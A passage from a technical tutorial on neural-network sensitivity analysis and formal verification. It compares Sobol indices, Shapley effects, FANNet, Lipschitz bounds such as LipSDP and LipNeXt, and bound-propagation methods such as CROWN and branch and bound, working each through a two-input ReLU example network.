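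total index of x_i ≤ C·ν_i / Var(y)

For an input uniform on an interval of length ℓ, C is ℓ²/π², or 0.405 for the example network. The slope for x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ν_1 = 0.5 and the bound is 0.405 · 0.5 / 0.889 = 0.23, while the true total index is 0.15. The slope for x2 is 2 or 1 with equal probability, so ν_2 = 2.5 and the bound is 1.14, which is uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1.

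The bound is loose in other cases too, and even for a straight line with a uniform input it is 22% too high. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) notes that it can be particularly high for interactions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises it by weighting slopes differently across the input's range. But Roustant and colleagues use the bound to discard inputs whose total index it shows to be below about 5%, so it only has to be tight for inputs with low indices. For that purpose, it hardly matters that an important input scores 1.14.

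The choice of input scale can make the bound useless. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a sum of two standard normal inputs, where the bound for each input equals its total index of one half. Converting each input to its percentile leaves the total indices unchanged but makes the bound infinite, because the slopes grow without limit at the ends of the range.

Jumps are a worse problem, because they can make the bound too low. A class label is constant almost everywhere and then changes abruptly, so all its computed slopes are zero, even though the input may determine the label. The analyst should therefore apply the measure to the continuous class scores. An input that only takes values in two separate ranges causes a similar problem. No Poincaré inequality holds for such an input, because the output can differ between the ranges while every slope within them is zero.

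### Correlated sensors

The derivation of the Sobol indices assumes independent inputs, but readings from two sensors that measure related quantities usually rise and fall together. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) points out that the output can then be split into separate parts in more than one way. The indices can still be computed, but they no longer identify where the variance comes from. Suppose the example network's two readings are always equal, so that y = 2·x1 = 2·x2. Either reading alone determines y, so both first-order indices are 1. Once one reading is fixed, the other cannot vary, so both total indices are 0.

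Shapley effects avoid this contradiction. The statistician Art Owen proposed them in 2014, applying to variance the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. For any group of inputs, the analyst computes the share of the output variance that knowing the group would explain. The Shapley effect of an input is the average increase in that share when the input is added to those already known, across all possible orders of adding the inputs. The effects are never negative and always sum to 1.

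*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, for independent inputs, each input's Shapley effect equals its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction involving that input. In the example network, this gives 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 for x1 and 0.875 for x2. If the two readings are always equal, each input's effect is 0.5. The calculation involves every subset of inputs, so the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) reduces the computation by replacing the model with a statistical approximation.

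One drawback of Shapley effects is that an input can receive credit merely for being correlated with another. Near (1, 0.5), the example network computes y = 2·x2 and ignores x1. If the two sensors have small normal errors with a correlation of 0.9, x1 still gets a Shapley effect of 0.9²/2, or about 0.41. This is a reasonable measure of how much the x1 reading reveals about the output, but replacing sensor x1 because of it would not make the output more accurate.

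It is often better to compute Sobol indices for the causes of the errors. Suppose each of the two sensors has its own independent error and both share a third from a common power supply, all with the same variance. At (0.5, 1) the shared error enters y twice, so it contributes four times as much variance as either sensor's own error. The Sobol indices are then 1/6 for each sensor's own error and 4/6 for the shared error, so the engineer can see that most of the variance comes from the power supply. This works only if the engineer knows the causes well enough to model them separately.

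### Intervals instead of distributions

Sobol indices and Shapley effects both require a distribution, and a data sheet often gives only limits. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, work with limits alone. They cut the range of one input into N pieces, leave the other inputs at their full ranges and compute an interval that encloses the output for each piece. If the input matters, knowing which piece it is in narrows the output interval. Their index is

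S_i = 1 − (average width of the output interval over the pieces) / (width for the full range)

Ochnio and de Angelis tested the subinterval method on a network with one input t and five ReLU neurons, trained to approximate a cubic curve. They let each of the network's 16 weights and biases vary by up to 1 in either direction, and analysed 31 values of t with N = 50. For comparison, they computed total Sobol indices from 8,192 samples per parameter. The two methods broadly agreed on which parameters mattered most, but their scores differed. The three highest were 0.54, 0.44 and 0.35 with subintervals, and 0.87, 0.79 and 0.68 with Sobol. The subinterval method took about 300 seconds per run, compared with 600 for Sobol. When they added a sixth neuron that could not affect the output, its three parameters scored exactly zero under both methods.

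They also tried estimating the intervals by sampling, which is necessary when the network's code is unavailable. Sampling made parameters with no influence appear to matter, and they advise against using it for more than five inputs.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the output range of an ordinary network because each input feeds many neurons and so appears more than once in the formula. Ochnio and de Angelis argue that interval arithmetic suits networks because no parameter appears twice, which is true of the weights and biases in their network but does not account for repeated inputs. In the example network, interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of each input, x1 and x2, as if they could take different values at the same time. It therefore bounds y between −2 and 4 on the operating domain, although the true range is 0 to 4. The subinterval indices are 0.25 for x1 and 0.75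 for x2 with exact output ranges and very fine pieces, but plain interval arithmetic gives 0.5 for both, so the indices no longer rank x2 above x1.

### FANNet and formal noise analysis

Formal methods can also identify which single inputs can change a decision. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) translates a small network into the language of a model checker, a program that searches all states of a formal model for violations. The paper defines an input node as insensitive to a given noise if adding that noise to the node leaves the predicted class unchanged. It defines noise tolerance as the largest noise on all input nodes that changes no correct classification, which makes it a robustness radius for a whole set of test inputs. Noise is measured as a percentage of each input value.

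By this measure, the example network at (1, 0.5) tolerates any noise below 100%. Only x2 is sensitive, and only to negative noise. The measure distinguishes positive from negative noise, which a variance cannot do.

The FANNet case study used a network that distinguishes two types of leukemia from the activity of five genes. The network had 20 hidden neurons, was trained on 38 samples and classified 94.12% of 34 test samples correctly. Naseer and colleagues started with a large noise range and reduced it until, at ±11%, the model checker found no more misclassifications. This figure assumes noise in whole percentage points, so it does not strictly cover an error of 10.5%. They also found no counterexample with positive noise on the fifth input and suggested that engineers could reserve expensive, precise measurements for the sensitive inputs.

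However, the search for counterexamples was not exhaustive, and a later tool found some that it had missed. *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks* (Naseer, 2024) describes this successor, FANNet+. The original tool listed every combination of noise values as a separate state. For a heart disease network with four noisy inputs and noise up to ±10%, that made 388,963 states, which FANNet+ reduced to three by treating the noise as a symbol. Verification became up to 8,000 times faster, so the tool could collect many more counterexamples in the same five minutes. Some of them did have positive noise on the fifth input of the leukemia network. The input was therefore less sensitive to positive noise but not insensitive to it, and the first result would not have justified buying a cheaper sensor.

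Naseer then switched to a model checker that computes probabilities. The fifth input was the most sensitive to negative noise and the least sensitive to positive noise. These differences disappeared when every normalised input received the same amount of noise, and Naseer concludes that norm-based noise is a poor model when inputs have very different scales. This is an argument against equal limits more than against boxes, because a box with a separate limit for each sensor would address the same problem.

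Another experiment compared ten networks trained on all the data with ten trained on equal numbers of samples from each type of leukemia. In the second group, the inputs were about equally sensitive to small negative noise. The ranking was therefore specific to the trained networks and their data, so an analyst has to repeat it after every retraining.

### What a ranking can support

The example network allows a direct comparison, with both inputs uniform on the operating domain for the global measures:

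| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| Change in y over a sweep through (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Derivative-based bound on the total index | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| Shapley effect | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Subinterval index, exact ranges | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Subinterval index, interval arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.5 |

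Nearly all of the measures rank x2 first, which is enough to decide what to work on first. Engineers would improve the sensor for x2 before the one for x1, and a search for counterexamples would start by lowering x2. A counterexample found this way is conclusive even if the ranking that led to it is rough.

A low score is much weaker evidence that an input doesn't matter. Suppose the example network had a third input, also uniform, that subtracted 5 from y whenever it was in the top 0.1% of its range. Since y is never above 4, subtracting 5 would always violate the requirement. Yet the third input would account for only 2.7% of the variance, so the 5% rule would remove it from the analysis. Screening by variance is safe for finding what drives typical behaviour, but it can't justify leaving an input out of a proof.

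In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) reject average sensitivity for safety verification because it is not sound. They replace it with maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the output for any disturbance up to a given size. At (1, 0.5) with errors of up to 0.3, the maximum sensitivity of the example network is 0.6. Their method works one layer at a time, keeping only the largest change in each layer, and gives an upper limit of 1.2. This limit is valid but too loose to prove that y stays above 0, because it allows y to fall to −0.2.

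## Bounding the largest possible response

Xiang, Tran and Johnson's method gives a limit of 1.2 for the example network, which is the allowed sensor error, 0.3, multiplied by 4. The 4 is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the input change. An analyst who knows L, or an upper bound on it, can bound the effect of a disturbance with a single multiplication.

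### From the constant to a certificate

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define the constant for any choice of norms on the input and output:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

The value of L depends on the norms. The L-infinity norm belongs to the box of disturbances and the L2 norm to the ball.

Suppose a network's output must stay above a limit, and the nominal output exceeds that limit by a margin m. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a disturbance of size ε lowers the output by at most L·ε, so the requirement holds for every disturbance smaller than m/L. This radius is the Lipschitz certificate. Replacing L with an upper bound gives a smaller but still valid radius.

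For a network with one output, L is the gradient's largest size in a convex domain. If disturbances are measured in the L2 norm, the gradient's size is its ordinary length. If they are measured in the L-infinity norm, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, because the worst disturbance moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction. The example network has the gradients (0, 2) and (1, 1) on its operating domain. Their lengths are 2 and 1.41, and the absolute slopes of each add up to 2, so L is 2 in either norm. With a margin of 1 at the nominal reading, the certified radius is 0.5, which is also the true robustness radius.

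A classifier keeps its answer c as long as the score f_c stays above every other score f_j. Each difference f_c − f_j has its own Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius is the smallest value obtained by dividing each difference by its constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines the radius this way. A common shortcut uses one L2 constant, L, for the whole vector of scores. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the change in the vector, so the radius is m/(√2·L), where m is the gap between the two highest scores. If L is 1 and the top scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the certified radius is about 0.35. Omitting the √2 would give a radius of 0.5, which this bound does not prove.

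### Multiplying the layers

The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1. For a weight matrix, the L-infinity constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the L2 constant is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

| Norm | Hidden layer | Output layer | Product | True L | Certified radius |
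|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| L2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The L-infinity product is twice the true constant because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The input of the first hidden neuron, x1 + x2, changes most when both readings move in the same direction, and the input of the second, x1 − x2, changes most when they move in opposite directions. The product is calculated as if both happened at once. In the L2 norm, the product is exact because the hidden layer's weight matrix stretches every direction by √2, so the change that reaches the output layer can be in the direction that affects the output most and still be stretched by the full √2.

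This matters for the example requirement, which allows errors of up to 0.3 in each sensor. A certified L-infinity radius of 0.25 is too small to prove it. But the corners of the box of allowed errors are 0.42 from the nominal reading in the L2 norm, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers the whole box and proves the requirement. Both calculations take seconds, so it is worth trying both.

Products get looser with depth because the errors multiply. If each of 20 layers contributes a factor that is 1.5 times too large, the product is about 3,300 times too large. The product overestimates the response of a real network because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, and because inactive neurons block part of the change. Carelessly chosen constants for the activation functions loosen the bound further. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers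 gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, a constant of 1 when the correct value is 1/4. The bound is still valid with the larger value, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times looser.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, measured the effect on randomly generated networks with 40 neurons per layer. With 5 layers, the L2 product was about 6 times as large as the bound from LipSDP, a tighter method. With 25 layers it was more than 11,000 times as large.

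### The semidefinite bound, LipSDP

LipSDP accounts for how changes in different neurons depend on one another. Its only assumption about the activation function is that the slope between any two points lies within known limits, which are 0 and 1 for a ReLU.

The method can be followed by hand on the example network. Take any two readings that differ by d = (d1, d2). The inputs of the hidden neurons then differ by v1 = d1 + d2 and v2 = d1 − d2. Call the differences in the neurons' outputs a1 and a2. Because of the slope limits, each a_i lies between 0 and v_i, so the product a_i(v_i − a_i) is never negative. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers λ_i and the smallest L for which

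L²·‖d‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λ_i·a_i(v_i − a_i)

holds for all values of d and a. The right side cannot be negative, so the left side cannot be either, and L is a valid bound. For the example network, Δy = a1 − a2, and the multipliers λ1 = λ2 = 4 prove L = 2:

4(d1² + d2²) − (a1 − a2)² = 4a1(v1 − a1) + 4a2(v2 − a2) + 2(v1 − a1)² + 2(v2 − a2)² + (a1 + a2)²

The first two terms on the right are the slope conditions and the others are squares, so the total is never negative.

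For a larger network, the condition requires a large matrix, built from the weights and the multipliers, to have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Minimising L² under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The program does not involve the biases, so the bound holds over the whole input space and for any biases.

The original version of LipSDP also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons, and researchers later found counterexamples to it. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) avoid the problem by giving each neuron its own multiplier. An assessor who receives a LipSDP bound should check which version the software uses.

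The main drawback is the amount of computation, which according to ul Abdeen and colleagues grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani call the growth exponential in depth, but their measurements look closer to cubic. With 40 neurons per layer, going from 10 to 25 layers raised the running time from 7.2 to 97.7 seconds, a factor of 13.5. Cubic growth would give a factor of 15.6.

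### Going layer by layer

Each layer of a feedforward network interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the LipSDP matrix is zero except in blocks along and next to its diagonal. ECLipsE, an earlier method by Xu and Sivaranjani, uses this structure to split the large problem into a sequence of small ones. It solves for each layer's multipliers in turn, using only two consecutive weight matrices and a "messenger matrix" that summarises all the earlier layers. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the network's depth.

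The messenger matrix is essential because treating the layers independently gives the norm product again. In that case, ul Abdeen and colleagues show, each small problem returns the square of its layer's largest singular value. For fixed multipliers, splitting the problem by layer does not loosen the bound. But ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers before it considers the later layers, so its choices are usually not the best for the whole network. On a network with 25 layers of 40 neurons, ECLipsE gave a bound of 9.0 in 29 seconds, compared with 2.1 in 98 seconds for LipSDP.

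### Limiting the input region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local recovers some of this loss by bounding L only within a ball around a given input. At each layer, it computes every neuron's input at the centre of the ball and how far that value can move within the ball. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout, its slope is exactly 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is exactly 0. Narrower slope limits can only tighten the bound. The biases now matter, because they help to determine which neurons are active.

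Within a ball of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 1), the example network's first neuron stays active. The second stays inactive, because its input is −0.5 at the centre and can change by at most √2·0.3 ≈ 0.42. The network therefore computes y = x1 + x2 throughout the ball, and L falls from 2 to 1.41. The output can drop by at most 0.42. This bound is exact, whereas the global constant gives a bound of 0.6.

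A local constant is valid only inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and the ball's radius. At (0.5, 1) the margin is 1.5. The local constant of 1.41 applies up to a distance of 0.35, where the second neuron can switch on, so it certifies a radius of only 0.35. The global constant certifies 0.75, and the true L2 radius is 1. The usual remedy is to try several ball sizes and keep the largest certified radius.

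The next table gives bounds and running times for the networks with 40 neurons per layer, all with five inputs and two outputs. The local methods cover a ball of radius 1. The accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local solves for one multiplier per neuron, while the fast formula replaces this optimisation with a direct calculation.

| Layers | Norm product | LipSDP | Local, accurate | Local, fast formula |
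|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.8 (7 s) | 4.6 (7 s) | 7.9 (0.04 s) |
| 10 | 81.7 | 2.0 (7 s) | 2.1 (14 s) | 7.8 (0.1 s) |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.9 (21 s) | 6.2 (25 s) | 31.8 (0.2 s) |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.2 (51 s) | 0.17 (32 s) | 42.8 (0.3 s) |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.1 (98 s) | 1.3 (44 s) | 62.4 (0.3 s) |

LipSDP is still tighter on the shallower networks, even though it covers the whole input space. To run it on the larger ones, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split each network into ten-layer pieces, and multiplying the pieces' constants brings back some of the norm product's looseness. For 70 layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP with splitting gave a bound of about 37,500 in 14 minutes on three processor cores. The accurate local version gave about 11,000 in 16 minutes on one core, and the fast formula gave 31 million in under 3 seconds. The norm product was about 10^15.

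Some of the other gains were very large, but they came from untrained networks with random weights. For 40 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 443 with the divided LipSDP to 0.00005. A constant that small means that the output hardly responds to the input, so few people would want to certify such a network.

In a more informative test, Xu and Sivaranjani trained a handwritten-digit classifier that had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, adding a penalty on large derivatives. The norm product was 236. For balls of radius 0.5, the method's bound was 60 at all 20 sample points, nearly four times smaller than the norm product, with no noticeable help from local information. For balls of radius 1/256, the bounds fell to between 5.5 and 9.7. After trying eight ball sizes at each point, they certified an average radius of 0.012, which is about six times the radius from the norm product and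 equivalent to changing a single pixel by 3 of 255 grey levels.

The true radii are probably much larger than the certified ones. A gradient-based attack of size 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images. This comparison is rough, because the sample points may not resemble those images and a failed attack does not prove robustness. Still, it suggests that most of the gap comes from the bound being loose.

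### Exact values and sampled gradients

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, and every combination that some input can produce has its own gradient. The example network has four combinations, with gradients (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), which are few enough to check one by one. A hundred ReLUs have about 10^30 combinations.

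Computing gradients at many inputs and taking the largest gives a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If all the sampled readings of the example network had x1 below x2, the estimate in the L2 norm would be 1.41. Dividing the margin of 1.5 at (0.5, 1) by 1.41 gives a radius of 1.06, but the reading (0.5, 0) is only 1 away and violates the requirement. Luo and colleagues use a gradient search to check their formulas for activation functions, and it works well for that purpose.

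A lower estimate is still useful for judging how much a proven bound could improve. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani's accurate bound fell from about 85,000 in a ball of radius 0.2 to 0.009 in a ball of radius 0.04. In the smallest ball it was 0.0015, the same as the size of the gradient at the centre, so no valid bound could be lower.

### Networks built to have a small constant

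Designers can build a network for which the simple product is already nearly tight, instead of looking for a tighter bound on an existing network. They usually give every layer an L2 constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice for the weights because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Like the example network's hidden layer, they stretch no direction more than any other.

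Training normally destroys orthogonality, because a gradient step changes the weights in arbitrary directions. LipNeXt, an image classifier by Hu and colleagues, instead multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation at every step. They approximate the rotation with a short series and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also had to replace the convolutions, the small weighted averages that image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some of its feature channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

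The usual score for these networks is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proven locally robust at a stated perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters classified 85.0% correctly. Its certified accuracy was 73.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. A perturbation of the larger size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a picture, changes each value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. With artificially generated training images and twice as many parameters, accuracy rose to 92.7%, and certified accuracy rose to 81.7% at the smaller radius and 55.8% at the larger.

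The guarantee reduces accuracy much more on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, classified 57.0% correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy to 22.4%. Conventional classifiers have exceeded 80% on ImageNet for years.

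These results improve on earlier networks of this kind, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. At a radius of 1, the earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%, but it had only 51 million parameters. At a radius of 36/255, the best earlier result was 40.7%, achieved with generated training images. LipNeXt scored half a percentage point higher without them. In their scaling tests, Hu and colleagues also found that making networks wider kept improving results, while going from 64 to 128 layers barely helped.

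### Where a Lipschitz bound fits

A Lipschitz bound is most useful when the check has to run on the device, because the heavy calculation is done once before deployment and each reading then needs only one comparison. For the example network with errors of up to 0.3 and L = 2, the monitor accepts an output only if y is above 0.6. The nominal reading passes, but the monitor rejects the reading (1, 0.25), which gives y = 0.5 and which an error of 0.3 can turn into a violation. With the loose bound of 4, the threshold would be 1.2 and the monitor would reject the nominal reading too. Rounding on the device can invalidate a certificate that is only just large enough, so the threshold needs some extra margin.

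The method suits regression well because L·ε bounds the deviation in the output's own units. A global constant also bounds the difference between the outputs for any two inputs. The earlier claim that readings within 0.1 of each other give outputs within 0.2 therefore follows from L = 2 in the L-infinity norm, without a two-copy query.

The analysis can also handle many inputs, though the analyst first has to scale inputs in different units by their tolerances. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs, which helps when a few sensors dominate.

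The bound is a poor choice for a deep network trained without it in mind, as the digit classifier's radius of 0.012 suggests. It is also a poor choice for disturbances that move many inputs together. Raising the brightness of a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image by 0.1 is an L2 change of 3.2, far beyond the radii at which LipNeXt was tested. The analyst can reuse the extra input layer from the runway study and bound the constant with respect to the brightness shift alone. Even then, L covers both rises and falls in the output, so a steep but harmless rise reduces the certified radius as much as a steep fall. Bound propagation avoids this loss because it computes separate lower and upper limits for the actual perturbation set.

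## Proving that no allowed disturbance causes a violation

Verification programs usually look for a counterexample first, because one is enough to prove that a violation exists. If the search fails, they compute a quick lower bound on the output and tighten it if it is too low. If the tighter bound is still too low, they split the problem into smaller ones until they have decided them all or time runs out. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program in the 2026 verification competition, follows the early part of this sequence. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs a gradient-guided search, then computes two increasingly tight bounds, and returns "unknown" if none of these steps gives an answer.

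In the example network, let each sensor err by up to e around the nominal reading (1, 0.5). Since y = x2 + min(x1, x2), the output is lowest when both readings are as low as possible, where it equals 1 − 2e. A perfect method would therefore prove y > 0 for every e below the robustness radius of 0.5.

### Searching for a counterexample

Random search draws readings from the set and runs the network on each one. It works well when violations fill a reasonable share of the set. If 1% of the set violates the requirement, 500 draws have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one violation. When the network has thousands of inputs, the share is often far too small for random search to work well.

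Gradient-guided search uses the network's slopes to choose where to look next. The usual version, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start at a random reading in the set.
2. Compute the slopes of y with one backward pass.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that lowers y.
4. If an input has left the box, return it to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat, and after a number of steps start again from another reading.

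With e = 0.5, the only violations are on the edge x2 = 0, which random draws miss, as they did in the operating domain. Starting from the readings (0.6, 0.9), PGD reaches a violation after nine steps of 0.1. The slope of y with respect to each reading is 1 there, so PGD lowers both. The first reading stops at its lower limit of 0.5 after one step, while the second continues down to 0, which gives y = 0.

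The search only goes downhill, so in a larger network it can end at a local minimum that is not the global one. Restarts reduce this risk but can't remove it. With e = 0.45, PGD ends at y = 0.1, which is the true minimum, but the search doesn't prove that. The value is still useful as an upper bound on the minimum.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest bound comes from passing ranges instead of numbers through the layers. In the example network:

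- x1 + x2 lies between 1.5 − 2e and 1.5 + 2e
- x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 2e and 0.5 + 2e

The output is lowest if h1 takes its smallest value and h2 its largest, so

y ≥ (1.5 − 2e) − (0.5 + 2e) = 1 − 4e

Interval propagation proves the requirement for e below 0.25. The L-infinity norm product gave the same radius, because both methods combine worst cases that cannot occur together. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) calls interval propagation the fastest and least precise of the bound propagation methods. It takes little longer than an ordinary run of the network.

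### The triangle relaxation

Linear bounds avoid much of this loss because they express each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs. The formula is exact as long as the ReLU cannot switch. A neuron is unstable if it may be active for some readings in the set and inactive for others.

In the example network, the second neuron stays active while e is below 0.25, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The first reading cancels out, and the lower bound is exactly 1 − 2e. Interval propagation misses this cancellation because it tracks each neuron's range of values rather than its formula in terms of the inputs.

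Above 0.25 the second neuron is unstable and needs an approximation. Write z for its input, h for its output, and l and u for the limits of z, with l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). It bends upwards, so the straight line between its two end points lies on or above it everywhere. This gives three linear conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

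Together these conditions enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used them to approximate a whole network by a linear program.

### Substituting backwards

The program now works from the output towards the inputs. It starts with y as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by a line below its graph, and each neuron that has a negative weight by the line above. The result is a formula in the inputs of those neurons, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. The program substitutes these sums and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain:

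y ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + c

The minimum of a linear formula over a box is easy to find because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its highest. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) proved that the procedure is sound and named it CROWN. It also covers smooth activations such as the sigmoid, for which the lines are tangents or chords of the curve.

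For the example network with e = 0.45, z lies between −0.4 and 1.4. The second neuron has weight −1 at the output, so the upper line applies, h2 ≤ (7/9)·(x1 − x2 + 0.4). Substituting it gives

y ≥ x1 + x2 − (7/9)·(x1 − x2 + 0.4) = (2·x1 + 16·x2 − 2.8)/9

At the lowest corner, (0.55, 0.05), this is −0.1. The same calculation for any e of 0.25 or more gives y ≥ 1.25 − 3e, which proves the requirement up to e = 0.417. This covers the example requirement, which allows errors of up to 0.3, where the bound is 0.35.

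The lines depend on the limits l and u, which must also be computed in a deep network. Interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the first hidden layer. For later layers, CROWN runs the same backward substitution from every neuron, one layer at a time. Ehlers instead solves two linear programs per neuron, one for its lowest value and one for its highest, with the negated requirement among the constraints. The resulting limits are tighter because they hold only for readings that could be counterexamples. He can then use them to improve the triangles and solve the programs again.

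### Adjusting the slopes

The triangle has two lower sides, but backward substitution can use only one line at a time. Any line h ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The lower bound on y in the example never uses this line, but the upper bound does:

y ≤ x1 + x2 − α·(x1 − x2)

With e = 0.45, α = 0 gives a limit of 2.4 and α = 1 gives 1.9, the true maximum. Around the reading (0.5, 1), however, α = 0 is best. No simple rule picks the best slopes in a network with thousands of unstable neurons, so the α-CROWN method starts with a guess for the slopes and improves them all together by gradient ascent on the bound. Every intermediate setting gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

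*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when l and u are fixed, backward substitution with the best possible slopes gives the same bound as the linear program over all the triangles. Backward substitution consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, whereas linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel. In the example with e = 0.45, the linear program also gives a bound of −0.1, because at the worst corner the triangle allows h2 to be 0.7 when its true value is 0.5.

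### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound removes this error by treating the two states of an unstable neuron separately. The program keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes its lower bound. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is finished. Otherwise the program picks an unstable neuron and puts two new subproblems on the list, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. When the list is empty, the requirement holds.

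With e = 0.45, one split is enough for the example network:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 − x2 < 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

| Method | Lower bound on y | e = 0.3 | e = 0.45 | Proves y > 0 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1 − 4e | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.25 − 3e (for e ≥ 0.25) | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
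| Linear relaxation, one split | 1 − 2e | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The value of 0.6 is lower than it needs to be. It comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), where x1 is larger than x2, so that corner does not belong to the second case at all. Ordinary bound propagation can't make use of the condition x1 − x2 < 0. Wang and colleagues add it to the formula with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

y ≥ x1 + x2 + β·(x1 − x2)

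The added term is never positive where the condition holds, so the bound is valid for every β. With β = 1, the right side is 2·x1 and the bound rises from 0.6 to 1.1, which is the exact limit for this case. The program optimises the multipliers the same way it optimises the slopes.

The multipliers also let the program detect cases that cannot occur. If e is 0.2, x1 is always larger than x2, so the second case is empty. For β of 1 or more, the bound is 1.5 + 0.1·β, which grows without limit as β increases, so the program can discard the case. In a deep network, many combinations of neuron states are impossible for less obvious reasons. Without the multipliers, a program could fix the state of every neuron, still get a negative bound for an empty case, and never finish. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound is complete with β but not with plain CROWN.

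The choice of neuron to split strongly affects the amount of work. On one image classifier, Wang and colleagues compared a quick estimate of each neuron's benefit with a rule that tries out the few most promising neurons before choosing one. Trying them out reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds.

Splitting usually tightens the bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN, the program built on these methods, for five networks. The bound did not fall in 96.6 to 99.9% of the steps from a problem to its subproblem, depending on the network. It can fall because the program optimises the slopes again for each subproblem and may end up with worse ones. Because the bound rarely falls, Ren and colleagues split several neurons at once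 and skip the steps in between, which shortened the average verification time by 17 to 30%.

A program can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x2 in the example at 0.5, the second neuron is always active in the lower half, and linear bounds complete the proof for both halves. Plain interval propagation can also finish the proof at e = 0.45 if the program cuts the range of x1 into ten slices. Although x1 hardly influences the output, it makes the interval bound loose. The program should therefore split the input that causes this looseness, which need not be the input with the highest sensitivity.

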